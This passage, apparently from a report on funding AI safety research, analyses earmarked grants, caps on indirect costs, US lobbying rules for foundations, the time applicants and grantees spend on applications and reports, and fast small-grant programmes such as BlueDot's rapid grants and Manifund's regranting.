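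Donors might earmark money for politically attractive projects that would have gone badly anyway. To address this, Heinzel and colleagues used the fact that donors prefer some of the Bank's 17 types of loan to others. They predicted how likely each project was to have earmarked money, based on how common earmarking was among projects with the same type of loan in the same year, and found that a higher predicted likelihood was associated with worse ratings. This method can mislead if the type of loan affects ratings in some other way. They adjusted for that possibility but couldn't rule it out.

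The damage to performance also seems limited. Heinzel and colleagues did not find the same effect on whether projects achieved their objectives. When they analysed the five organisations separately, the drop in ratings was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. They suggest that the World Bank can partly offset the burden of earmarking on investment projects by giving them more staff time. That would explain why costs rose so much more than ratings fell.

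The World Bank is more like a pooled fund than a research group in that it passes donors' money on to others. A fund that accepts many restricted gifts should expect to spend more of its scarce staff time on them. If grantees' paperwork also grew by half, the four researchers would spend 150 hours on it instead of 100, at an extra cost of $2,500. That is 1.25% of a $200,000 grant but 12.5% of a $20,000 grant.

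*The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation* (Ihl, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on this subject and describes the evidence as scattered. The extra cost of supervision is a good reason to avoid unnecessary earmarks, but the small drop in ratings at development banks is weak evidence of how earmarking affects research grants.

### Reasons to earmark anyway

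Some donors will give only if they can choose the subject. Heinzel and colleagues point out that core funding stayed roughly level while earmarked funding grew, so earmarked money mostly added to development organisations' budgets. World Bank evaluators doubted that trust funds increased total aid, but the two findings are compatible because governments may have taken the money from their own aid programmes. A grantee needs to know whether a particular donor would have given it the same amount without the restriction.

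The displacement calculation shows how much a grantee gives up by accepting an earmark. Suppose a donor offers the four researchers either $100,000 for evaluations or $60,000 of general support. They have $60,000 of savings and would spend 90% of any budget on evaluations, so the earmark wouldn't change their spending unless it exceeded $540,000. They should take the $100,000. If the $100,000 were instead for policy research they don't want to do, it might pay for a new colleague but would do little for their existing work.

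Earmarks can also protect a topic that most grantmakers and researchers overlook. As the table shows, even a small earmark changes the plans of an organisation that would otherwise spend only 10% of its budget on the topic. But paying reluctant organisations is a poor way to get good research. A donor who thinks a topic is neglected should first look for people who already want to work on it. A fund restricted to that topic can look for them and still give them general support.

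Accountability is a weaker reason for earmarking. A donor who pays for a project can ask for a list of what the money bought, but if the grantee would have done the project anyway, the list doesn't show what the grant changed. The donor would learn more by reviewing everything the group achieved. Funders also sometimes treat a project description as a restriction when they only need it to judge the applicant. A fund can ask the four researchers for their plans and still let them change those plans later.

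### Calls, tracks and exclusions in AI safety

AI safety funders often earmark money by calling for proposals on named topics. Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, did this with *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed in October 2026. It covered computing hardware that people or communities own themselves, better ways for people and AI systems to coordinate, and AI-driven research in fields such as neuroscience. Grants were typically $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight also wanted AI to be the main tool in each project and gave strong priority to people who would work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hub. Grantees must make their work open source.

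Each condition on a grant may be sensible, but together they exclude a lot of good work. If each of four unrelated conditions ruled out half of all worthwhile projects, only one project in sixteen would meet all four.

Topic restrictions matter most when a funder accepts applications only through calls on set topics. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences ran calls on trustworthy AI, interpretability and multi-agent AI systems. According to Manifund, it doesn't accept unsolicited proposals, so a researcher with an idea outside those subjects couldn't apply. The GTR AI Safety Fund, by contrast, says it funds people rather than set projects and accepts proposals of one to three pages at any time.

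The Corrigibility Research Fund covers a narrow topic but lets recipients spend the money on anything. It has paid $75,000 in prizes for finished research. Prizes like these can't support someone who needs a salary to start the work.

An earmark can also benefit the donor. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million to safety research. Its awards can cover researchers' hours and the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. The experts' time, like cloud credits, may be worth less to a grantee than its stated value.

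The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom and Fairness Tracks are barely earmarks, since their evaluators could recommend any eligible application. The theme rounds the fund added in 2026, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, are real earmarks. Each theme has an estimated $2 million to $4 million and its own evaluators, who consider only applications for that theme. Applicants must also fill in an additional form.

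The three theme rounds will make up between 9% and 16% of the money from the fund's main and theme rounds in 2026, if they meet their estimates. The organisers want to reach work that may not have found support in the past. Separate rounds probably change where the money goes, because a climate group might struggle to compete with AI safety groups in the main round. But if Jaan Tallinn would have given the same total anyway, the theme rounds leave less money for applicants in the main round.

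Exclusions are negative earmarks, and their effect depends on whether the donor excludes an activity or any group that does it. Suppose the four researchers want to spend 10% of their $480,000 annual budget on public advocacy. If their main funder refuses to pay for advocacy, they need $48,000 from someone else, so the exclusion matters only if that funder supplies more than 90% of the budget. If the funder refuses to support any group that does advocacy, the researchers must give up either the advocacy or the grant, even if another donor would pay for the advocacy.

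Survival and Flourishing Corp's disputed 2026 rules excluded both inflammatory work and people who spread messages advocating violence. A funder should only refuse to deal with a whole group over conduct it would never want to be associated with.

### Whether researchers change their agendas to fit

If researchers readily change subject for money, a call for proposals on a set topic can create work in a neglected area, but it can also pull people away from better ideas. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined such calls from the NIH and found that it takes a substantial amount of money to move a biomedical scientist even slightly away from their usual subject. Such calls therefore probably attract mainly people who were already working on related topics.

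Organisations may be easier to influence than individual scientists. Weinlich and colleagues concluded from interviews and documents that earmarking had made UN agencies less strategic and more concerned with what donors wanted. Some agencies depended so heavily on restricted money that they put raising it ahead of their mission.

AI safety groups may or may not change subject to fit earmarked funding. They usually have no laboratory animals or specialised instruments to replace, so they can switch more cheaply than a biology lab. They also have few funders to choose from. A group with six weeks of money left will probably apply to any call it can plausibly fit, but one with two years left can wait for a better match.

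Some of the apparent change will be relabelling. The four researchers could describe the same experiments as work on evaluations, deception or monitoring AI agents, depending on the call for proposals. This does the research little harm, but it misleads a funder that counts applications to see whether interest in a topic has grown.

A fund could test how much its calls for proposals change what applicants work on by asking them what they would do with the same amount of unrestricted money. It should ask after making its funding decisions, so that applicants have less reason to say what it wants to hear. If most would do the same work, the fund could drop the restriction and lose little. If most would do something else, it should look closely at whether their own plans are better.

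### Limits on indirect costs

Many funders limit how much of a grant can pay for indirect costs, such as rent, accounting and management. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) capped these at 10% of direct research costs and allowed only overheads that directly support the funded work. Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* also set a 10% limit for universities. In its example, a $110 grant can include $100 of direct costs and $10 of indirect costs.

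A 10% limit on indirect costs allows $10,000 on a $110,000 grant if it is calculated on direct costs, or $11,000 if it is calculated on the whole award, as Schmidt Sciences' limit is. The definition of an indirect cost matters more than this difference. A group with one project might be able to charge all its rent to that project as a direct cost, while a group with five projects has to divide the rent among them or count it as overhead.

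A cap on indirect costs earmarks the rest of the grant for direct costs, so the grantee has to use unrestricted money to pay any indirect costs above the cap. Suppose $6,000 of the four researchers' $40,000 monthly spending is indirect. Their direct costs are $34,000, and a 10% cap lets them charge another $3,400 for indirect costs. They must cover the remaining $2,600 a month themselves. Over a year that is $31,200, more than half of their savings.

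Each additional grant that caps indirect costs adds to the shortfall. If an organisation's indirect costs are 25% of its direct costs and every funder pays only 10% of direct costs towards them, the organisation needs 15 cents of unrestricted money for each dollar of direct research. With $100,000 of unrestricted money, it can take on at most about $667,000 of such research.

Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard described the long-term effect in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2009). Funders expect unrealistically low overheads, so nonprofits underspend on management and equipment or report less than they spend. Funders then see the low figures and conclude their expectations were reasonable. Four youth charities in the article reported overheads of 13% to 22%, but their true overheads were 17% to 35%.

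The MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* is based on a better method. The foundation commissioned a study of tax filings from more than 130,000 American nonprofits to find out what financially healthy ones spend on indirect costs, and used the results as a benchmark. A cap should at least start from what it costs to run a sound organisation. But healthy organisations may be able to afford more overhead, so the benchmark doesn't prove that the spending made them healthy.

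The case for a cap is stronger at universities. They have other income, and their buildings and accounts departments would exist without a small grant from an AI safety fund. A funder may reasonably decline to pay a full share of those costs, but others then have to cover them. At American universities, this is often the federal government, which negotiates much higher rates.

In February 2025, the NIH tried to cap universities' indirect costs at 15%, citing in part the low rates that private foundations pay. A federal court blocked the cap that April, and an appeals court upheld the decision in January 2026. The rate in force is still worth checking before applying for federal money, because the amounts are large. AI Forge, a programme of the US research agencies DARPA and NSF, offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for work on subjects such as interpretability and control.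 If indirect costs were 55% of all direct costs, about $968,000 of an award would go to direct research costs. At 15%, that would rise to $1.3 million, but the university would have to cover the lost overhead from other income.

An AI safety fund supporting a small nonprofit should either pay a fair share of its actual indirect costs or give general support, which avoids having to decide how much of those costs to cover. A low cap on indirect costs saves the fund little on a $200,000 grant, and can force the nonprofit to spend the reserves that would keep it going if its next grant arrived late.

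### Foundation money and lobbying

American law prevents some funders from earmarking money for lobbying. Lobbying here means asking legislators to support or oppose specific legislation, or urging the public to do so. A fair and thorough analysis of a bill generally doesn't count, even if it reaches a conclusion. A private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying must pay a tax of 20% of the amount.

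But the foundation may give general support to a public charity, and the charity may then choose to spend some of it on lobbying, which the foundation is not allowed to fund directly. The foundation must not agree to that use, even informally.

Foundations can also support a project that includes some lobbying. Suppose the four researchers run a public charity and plan a $200,000 project on testing standards for AI models, with $30,000 for lobbying on a bill. A foundation may give up to $170,000, the part of the budget that isn't for lobbying. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so a second foundation may give the other $30,000, as long as neither earmarks its money for the lobbying.

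The charity also has its own limit. If it chooses the fixed limits in the tax code, it may spend 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending on lobbying and smaller shares of anything above that, with total lobbying capped at $1 million a year. The four researchers, with a budget of $480,000, could spend $96,000, of which at most $24,000 could go on appeals to the public. If they work under a fiscal sponsor, their lobbying counts towards the sponsor's limit, so they need to ask how much of it they may use.

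A pooled fund that is a public charity can earmark money for lobbying, which makes it useful to a group whose other money comes from foundations. The grant does count towards the fund's own lobbying limit. Some foundations go further than the law requires and forbid grantees to use any of the grant for lobbying. For a group working on AI legislation, removing that restriction may be worth more than a slightly larger grant.

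## Setting application and reporting requirements

An unrestricted grant is worth less if the application and reports take weeks. Applicants the fund turns down also lose the time they spent applying. A fund should count all of this time as part of what it takes to make its grants.

### What applicants spend between them

In grantmaking.ai's $1 million round, 33 of 581 applications won a grant. This example assumes an applicant's time is worth $50 an hour, half the rate in the earlier pooling example, because small grants attract many people early in their careers. The table shows what the round cost applicants, depending on how long each application took.

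| Hours per application | Cost to all applicants | Cost per grant awarded | Share of the $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $29,000 | $880 | 3% |
| 5 | $145,000 | $4,400 | 15% |
| 20 | $581,000 | $17,600 | 58% |

Grant recipients are the wrong people to ask whether this much application work is reasonable, because it was well worth it for them. A recipient who spent 20 hours on the form gave up $1,000 of time for an average grant of about $30,000. The 548 unsuccessful applicants accounted for 94% of the total time spent applying.

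A fund can reduce this waste by telling people with off-topic projects not to apply. The round's reviewers screened out 143 applications, according to Manifund. If half were off topic and took five hours each, a clearer notice would have saved about $18,000 of people's time. The European AI & Society Fund had a similar problem when organisations that wanted to adopt AI applied to a programme with a different purpose. In *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call*, the fund considers publishing examples of work it doesn't support.

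Failed applications can also be useful if other funders read them. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications in the grantmaking.ai round, but at least 58 of those received no funding. Funding those 58 at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million. Because the applications were mostly public, another donor could start from that list.

These odds are not unusual for small grants. The blog Astral Codex Ten's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025, or about one in sixteen (*ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025).

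### How long scientists spend on proposals

Applications to public science funders take far longer. Herbert and colleagues (2013) surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. A new proposal took 38 days on average and a resubmitted one 28 days, according to *Can't We Do Better?*, an Austrian study of what proposals cost. Herbert and colleagues estimated from 285 completed surveys that the applicants' time was worth 14% of the funding.

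*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found something similar at two British research councils. It estimated that applying for and assessing grants costs 13% of the grants' value, and that applicants bear 89% of this cost. Only 11% of the people surveyed responded, and researchers annoyed by the process may have been more likely to answer. But a 2006 study of British research councils also estimated 13%.

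At five hours per application, the grantmaking.ai round would have used up about the same share. So if only one in eighteen applicants succeeds, a five-hour form for small grants can be as wasteful as a proposal that takes more than a month.

Longer proposals don't clearly help applicants. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists and found that an average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and the co-investigators another 55. The time spent on a proposal was unrelated to whether it won, though researchers who submitted more proposals got more money. This doesn't prove that effort is useless, since people with weak ideas may spend longer trying to improve them.

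Some of the effort of applying is worthwhile even without a grant, because writing a proposal can sharpen an idea or start a collaboration, and the text may be useful for another application. Von Hippel and von Hippel's respondents reported modest benefits of this kind.

A shorter form doesn't remove all the work of applying. British health researchers interviewed for *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort* described spending time finding a suitable funder, working out costs and getting approval inside their universities. Small AI safety groups have fewer people to consult, so they should benefit more from a short form.

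### Why scarce grants waste more effort

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, explain why competition can consume much of a grant programme's value. In their model, each researcher has a project of value *v* and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal is more likely to win but takes more time away from research. The researcher chooses the strength *x* that maximises

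(*v*₀ + *v*)*η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*)*c*(*v*, *x*)

Here *η*(*x*) is the chance of winning, *c*(*v*, *x*) is the value of the research given up to write the proposal, and *k* is the fraction of that value recovered because writing improves the idea. The term *v*₀ is any private reward for winning, such as a promotion.

Gross and Bergstrom assume that a strong proposal is easier to write for a good project than for a bad one. If reviewers judge perfectly, only researchers whose projects are good enough to win will apply. They must all write proposals strong enough that nobody with a worse project would find it worthwhile to compete. For the weakest winner, the effort of writing such a proposal is as great as the benefit of the grant.

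The table applies this to the paper's example numbers, where project values range from 0.25 to 1 and there is no private reward.

| Share of researchers funded | Average value of a funded project | Value lost to writing, per funded project | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

When fewer researchers get grants, the funded projects are better, but the wasted effort grows faster than their quality. If 15% of applicants are funded, a private reward of 0.25 would raise the loss from 0.63 to 0.85, which is more than the funded projects are worth. This may matter for AI safety researchers whose next salary depends on winning a grant, because they have a strong private reason to keep polishing their applications.

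Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the table is not a forecast. The model also assumes that researchers know how hard their competitors work and can always improve a proposal by spending more time on it. These assumptions fit an established science programme better than the first round of a new fund with a short application form.

### Shorter forms, second stages and lotteries

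The Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation tested short proposals in four rounds in 2012 and 2013. According to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, applicants spent about seven days on each proposal, and the centre announced its decisions within six to eight weeks. Seven days is less than a fifth of the time Herbert and colleagues found.

Even short proposals take up a lot of time in total if too many people write them. Valued at A$400 a day, the time eligible applicants spent was worth about 80% of the money awarded in 2012 and 31% in 2013. The share fell mainly because the number of eligible applications dropped from 163 to 65, though the budget also grew a little. Each proposal took slightly longer to write in 2013, but the drop in applications more than made up for this.

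A fund with many applicants can ask for very little at first and request more only from those with a real chance of a grant. If grantmaking.ai had asked all 581 applicants for one hour's work and the best 100 for another ten, the total would have been 1,581 hours, or $79,000. That is a little over half the cost of a five-hour form for everyone. The finalists would have had a one-in-three chance of a grant. UK AISI's Alignment Project used a similar two-stage process.

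A second application stage saves time only if the first is short. Pollitt and colleagues cite a study of the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme that found applicants spent 27 days on a single-stage application and 43 on a multi-stage one that included an interview. At New Zealand's Marsden Fund, about three-quarters of writing time went into first-stage proposals. Extra stages also delay the decision, which hurts applicants who are running out of money.

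Very short application forms work less well for unusual ideas. EA Grants, an early programme of small grants, asked for brief applications because long ones seemed too burdensome for both applicants and evaluators. Its *Effective Altruism Grants project update* reports that this hurt projects that were hard to describe briefly. When the programme couldn't judge an application, it asked for more information. BlueDot's rapid grants shorten the process further, with a form that takes about 15 minutes and an average decision time of five days.

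A common application can save most of what a pool saves, as the pooling example showed. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes a profile that applicants keep up to date and share with any funder, so they don't have to answer the same background questions again. But the profile saves applicants very little if a funder accepts it and then sends its own 20-hour form.

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and then draw the winners at random. Suppose 45% of researchers qualify and a third of those win, so the fund supports 15% of all researchers. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the net gain per funded project is 0.28, compared with 0.18 when reviewers pick the top 15%. The lottery does better even though its funded projects are worse on average, because researchers put less work into a proposal that can earn only a one-in-three chance.

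There is less evidence from real lotteries. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* links a lottery in one German funding line to lower estimated costs and a larger share of women. That lottery came before review, not after it, so the result doesn't test Gross and Bergstrom's version. For an AI safety fund with a 45-minute form, a lottery would save little time and mostly lower quality. It makes more sense for choosing among finalists whom reviewers can't tell apart.

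### Applications written with AI

AI tools make applications quicker to write, but the total time spent on them may not fall. If each application takes half as long and twice as many people apply, applicants together spend as many hours as before. Each has half the chance of winning, and reviewers have twice as much to read.

AI use may also affect which proposals get funded. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined funded and unfunded proposals that two large American universities sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). At the NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement, even when comparing proposals from the same researcher. At the NSF there was no significant difference. AI may not have caused the difference at the NIH, since researchers might use it most on the proposals they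 care most about.

This study is useful because it had access to failed proposals. By contrast, Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, looked for signs of AI writing in 221,425 abstracts from American and British funders, all from successful proposals, so the sample can't show whether AI use improved anyone's chances.

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, proposals help reviewers choose because a weak idea is harder to present well. If AI can write a persuasive page about any idea, reviewers will learn less from proposals and have to rely more on finished work, referees and conversations. A 20-minute call with each of 100 finalists would take about 33 hours, which is feasible for a fund giving away $1 million.

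Coefficient Giving runs Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, and automatically filters out submissions that appear AI-generated. This saves scarce staff time, but the filter might reject a good founder who used AI to correct their English. A funder that uses such a filter should warn applicants in advance and have a person check a sample of the rejections.

### Matching the paperwork to the grant

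In 2008, Project Streamline, an effort by American grantmakers and nonprofits to reduce paperwork, criticised foundations for asking as much of small grantees as of large ones. Its report, *Drowning in Paperwork, Distracted from Purpose*, urged foundations to consider the "net grant", the amount left after the cost of getting and managing the money.

The table sets out a possible schedule for three sizes of grant. The hours are the grantee's, again at $50 each.

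| | $10,000 | $150,000 | $5M over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Form, 1 hour | Two pages, 4 hours | Two pages, 4 hours |
| Full application | None | Plan and budget, 16 hours | Plan, budget and references, 96 hours |
| During the grant | Nothing | One call, 2 hours | Yearly reports and accounts, 150 hours |
| At the end | One page and a list of spending, 2 hours | Short report and accounts, 18 hours | Outside review, 50 hours |
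| Total | 3 hours, $150 | 40 hours, $2,000 | 300 hours, $15,000 |
| Share of the grant | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Share if every grant requires 100 hours | 50% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

The smallest grant looks even worse than in the last row once we count unsuccessful applicants. If fifteen people apply for each $10,000 grant and each spends 20 hours, their time is worth $15,000, one and a half times the grant. With the one-hour form, it is worth $750.

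Strict requirements can cost more than the misuse they prevent, though the risk of misuse is the usual objection to light requirements. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $10,000, and grantees misspend 2% of the money because nobody checks closely. The fund loses $20,000. Preventing this with 20 more hours of paperwork per grantee would take 2,000 hours of their time, worth $100,000 at $50 an hour. The fund would do better to ask every grantee to keep receipts and then check five or ten of them at random. It can do this only where the law allows, because some grants carry legal reporting duties whatever their size.

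### What each report is for

Funders use reports to check spending, learn from the work, decide whether to give more and leave a public record. One long document usually serves all four purposes poorly. A grantee that needs its funding renewed has a reason to hide its failures from whoever decides on the renewal, and even more reason to leave them out of a public report.

| Use | What the grantee provides | When |
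|---|---|---|
| Proof of spending | A one-page statement, with receipts kept | Yearly or at the end |
| Learning | A private conversation, with notes | After a result or a failure |
| The next decision | A plan, a budget and months of runway | Well before the money runs out |
| Public record | A paragraph with links to the work | At the end |

Funders often time reports badly. The four researchers from the earlier example would write a final report after their six-month grant ended, but they would need a decision about renewal in the third or fourth month. A half-hour call at that point would be more useful to everyone than a careful ten-page report after the money has been spent.

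According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, the round's grantees must post public updates every quarter and tell the organisers if they receive other money during the round. If each update takes two hours, a year of updates costs $400, or 1.3% of the average grant, which is a reasonable price for a public record. Grantees are unlikely to be candid about mistakes in public, so the organisers should also talk to some of them privately.

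### The Grand Bargain's common report

Humanitarian donors have tried to agree on a common reporting form. In May 2016, governments, UN agencies and charities signed the Grand Bargain, a set of promises to make emergency aid more efficient, partly by simplifying reporting. Germany's foreign ministry then hired the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank, to design the form. *Harmonizing Reporting Pilot* (Gaus, 2019) describes how it was made and tested.

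The institute compared 21 forms from 19 donors and found eight questions that mattered to most of the donors. These cover overall performance, changes to the plan, how the grantee measured results, who benefited, how those people took part, risks, what happens when the project ends, and lessons. Donors may add up to three more from a list of six, on subjects such as value for money and the environment, so people call the form "8+3". Donors can also ask fewer questions, and they decide how long the answers should be and how often they want them. The form doesn't cover financial reports.

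The pilot ran in Iraq, Myanmar and Somalia from June 2017 to May 2019. It began with seven governments and four UN agencies as donors, and 24 organisations that would report to them. In more than 70 interviews, all but one of the people who had used the new form preferred it to the old ones. Nine of the eleven donors who answered a survey also liked it, and six thought the reports had improved.

However, the pilot barely tested the benefit of having several donors use the same form. Gaus analysed written feedback from 207 reports, and another donor had given the grantee the same form in only 17 cases. He also couldn't establish how much time the form saved. Some grantees said a report had taken eight hours and others two or three weeks, apparently because they were counting different things. Gaus acknowledges that the review wasn't independent, since his own institute had designed the form.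 The form's popularity therefore shows mainly that people like short, clear questions, which any funder can write without an international agreement.

Adoption was quick at first. The UN refugee agency, which has more than 1,000 partners, decided to use the form worldwide, as did the UN's humanitarian office for its pooled funds. ICVA (2021), a network of aid charities that led the work with Germany, counted six governments using it, while the UN's food and children's agencies were still deciding how far to adopt it. According to ICVA's *The Grand Bargain Explained*, a 2021 independent review listed common reporting among the areas where the agreement had changed practice across the system.

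Even so, a Grand Bargain joint statement (2025) still called for consistent use of the form nine years after the original promise. One donor in the pilot found the form easy to use but didn't want to continue unless larger donors joined. As with funders who wait for each other to pay for a project, each donor gains little from going first, because most of the saving goes to grantees, who are often afraid to ask for it.

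The agreement also left donors free to choose how often they wanted reports, and the frequency can matter more than the questions in them. If a quarterly report takes six hours, a grantee spends 24 hours a year on reporting. Shortening the form by a third would save eight hours a year, while asking for two reports instead of four would save twelve.

AI safety funders could agree on a common report more easily, since there are only about a dozen large ones. This would help groups such as FAR.AI that report to several of them. A person with one $10,000 grant would gain nothing from a common report, but would gain a lot if the funder asked for a single one-page report.

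### What funds tell their donors

Donors to a pooled fund trust it to choose grants, so the fund should report to them too. The most basic report is a public list of grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* goes further by including the amount, recipient and reasoning for 331 grants worth $5.1 million, made by 22 people whom Manifund trusts with budgets. Donors can see who chose a grant that turned out badly, and applicants can see what each person likes to fund, which may help some of them avoid applications that are unlikely to succeed.

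Even the largest public lists are incomplete. Coefficient Giving's database omits the Resolution and Redwood grants, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The database's 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds also fell from $97 million to $85 million in the second half of September 2026, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is harder to follow, because Manifund's own database lists an estimated $47 million in giving so far but itemises only 9% of it.

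Incomplete grant lists affect other funders as well as donors. A funder that doesn't know which grants have been made may pay for work that another funder has already paid for, or assume that somebody else is paying when nobody is.

A list of grants also doesn't explain why the fund chose them. The Long-Term Future Fund used to explain its choices in payout reports. In EA Funds' *December 2021* report, the fund said it had more grants and little staff time, and would probably write one sentence about most grants and more about the large or interesting ones. The last report covers May 2023 to March 2024, but the fund continued making grants until 2026. By November 2026, its database showed $0.69 million in grants for the year, while a chart from EA Funds showed $1.52 million.

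The cost of writing these reports doesn't justify such a gap. Half an hour on each of 150 grants would take 75 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that is $7,500, or about 0.1% of the $5 to $6 million the fund then gave away annually. However, the managers were part-time, and explaining old grants left them less time for waiting applicants. A fund that wants these reports should make them part of someone's paid job.

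Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and plans to publish quarterly reports. EA Funds says the reports will break down grants by subject and size, assess their impact and explain some of the fund's decisions. It has promised the first report before the end of 2026. By 1 November, the public database listed none of the fund's grants, but it also listed no third-quarter grants from any other EA fund, so it's too early to call the new fund secretive.

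Outside evaluators can check what a fund reports about itself. Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations on catastrophic risk. It says this conclusion doesn't apply to the new fund, which has different managers and a slightly different purpose. That is the right policy, but it means a fund may spend its first several million dollars before anyone outside has reviewed its choices.

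Giving What We Can is somewhat encouraged that the old managers gave the new fund roughly $1 million that they could have used to make grants themselves. This is weak evidence, because the new team had no track record at the time. Donors would learn more if the fund published its first ten decisions with reasons, including two or three anonymized refusals.

### Keeping some grants private

A fund that publishes every application will deter applicants who need confidentiality, and it won't know which proposals it missed. For example, a group may have found a weakness in a model that the developer hasn't fixed yet, a researcher may be applying while still employed at an AI company, or a policy group may not want its opponents to know its plans.

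Private grants escape the scrutiny that a public list allows, and a fund might be tempted to hide an embarrassing one. The Transformative AI Fund plans to decide with each grantee whether the work needs privacy, and to include private grants only in its totals. This is sensible, but the fund may make only about ten grants a quarter, so its totals can reveal the size of a private grant. If a report gives a total of $1 million and the public list adds up to $930,000 with one grant missing, readers can work out that the private grant was $70,000.

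The fund could avoid this by reporting the number of private grants and their rough total value once a year. It could also show the full list to an outside evaluator who agrees to keep it confidential. The evaluator could then confirm that the grants fit the fund's purpose and didn't go to the managers' friends.

Applicants also need to know before they start writing what will become public. The grantmaking.ai round published most of each application but let applicants keep sensitive details private. A fund can do this by marking each question on the form as public or private. It should also tell applicants whether it will name those it rejects, since a public rejection could hurt their chances with the next funder.

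## Making small and urgent grants to individuals and new organisations

A short form saves the applicant time, but the funder still has to assess the project, check the recipient, agree terms and send the money. This takes almost as long for a $20,000 grant as for a $2 million one. If the work takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000, which is 20% of the smaller grant and 0.2% of the larger one.

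For a large funder, the lost time matters more than the $4,000. As with renewals, each week a Coefficient grantmaker spends on a small grant delays nearly $600,000 of other grants. If that money were never granted, a $20,000 grant that took a week would need to do almost 30 times as much good per dollar as the other grants would have done to justify the time.

EA Funds thinks that whether a pilot project runs at all often depends on a first $25,000, and that large funders can rarely assess grants of that size or reply within weeks. EA Funds was describing its own niche to donors, but Coefficient Giving's behaviour supports the claim. Coefficient used to fund people moving into the field through its own programme and aimed to decide within six weeks. It began assessing these applications jointly with BlueDot in May 2026, then handed the programme over to BlueDot in September with a grant to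 support it. BlueDot decides on similar grants in 12 days on average. But applicants BlueDot turns down can no longer try Coefficient's programme, and much of BlueDot's money still comes from Coefficient.

### Making each decision cheaper

To keep the cost of assessment to 5% of a $3,000 grant, a funder whose assessors cost $100 an hour can spend only 90 minutes per grant awarded. If it approves one application in three, that leaves 30 minutes for each application.

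BlueDot works on roughly this scale. Its grants average $7,200 across two very different programmes. By 1 November 2026, according to Manifund, it had made 1,181 rapid grants of about $3,000 each and 95 career transition grants of about $59,000 each. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* gives a later count of 1,359 rapid grants worth $4.3 million, and adds 19 seed grants for new projects and 11 media grants. It lists only 84 career grants, perhaps because BlueDot had moved some into the newer programmes.

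BlueDot Impact's first 77 rapid grants totalled just over $50,000, according to its *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Most provided a few hundred dollars for computing to people connected with BlueDot's courses. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and later to $20,000. Recipients get a single payment. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, they must get written approval for major changes and send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

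In the 17 days before 1 November, BlueDot added 104 rapid grants, about nine per working day. Manifund estimates that BlueDot has the equivalent of one full-time person working on grants. If one person made all these decisions, they had less than an hour per approval, even before any time spent on refusals or career grants. BlueDot is more likely to fund its own course participants, alumni and facilitators, and other active members of the field, so it or someone it trusts has often already seen an applicant's work, which probably makes this speed possible.

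BlueDot checks more carefully before making a career grant, which can reach $200,000. It may read work samples, contact a reference and interview the applicant. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, grantees then send weekly updates, talk regularly with BlueDot and return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. If each update takes half an hour, a year of updates takes 26 hours, worth $1,300 at $50 an hour, or about 2% of the average career grant. The updates let BlueDot find out within weeks that a plan isn't working, but this limits its loss only if it pays in instalments or can recover unspent money.

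### Giving individuals a budget

A funder can also let people outside its staff make grants. Manifund calls them regrantors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls them speculators, and Lightcone Commons calls them direct grantors. These grantmakers can each approve a grant without waiting for a committee or a funding round.

| Programme | Who decides | Stated time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | Staff | 5 days on average |
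| BlueDot career grants | Staff | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot seed grants | Staff | About 4 weeks |
| Manifund regrants | One regrantor | Usually under 2 weeks |
| Speculation grants | One speculator | 1 week at the earliest, no deadline |
| Lightcone direct grants | One direct grantor | Aims for 1 to 2 weeks in future rounds |

At Manifund, a regrantor usually talks to the recipient and then writes a public explanation. Manifund checks that the grant is legitimate, legal and within its mission. Between April 2025 and June 2026, 13 regrantors made 146 grants worth $2 million, an average of about $14,000 each.

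Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that many people would choose their first $100,000 of grants better than a professional grantmaker chooses their last $100,000. This is plausible because most people in the field know a few promising projects that nobody else has noticed. It favours giving many people small budgets. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others.

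Regrantors don't always use their local knowledge. In the 2025 programme, about 31% of the money went to Forethought, Lightcone Infrastructure and Apart Research, which already had track records. These groups may well have needed the money, but a larger fund could have found them without regrantors.

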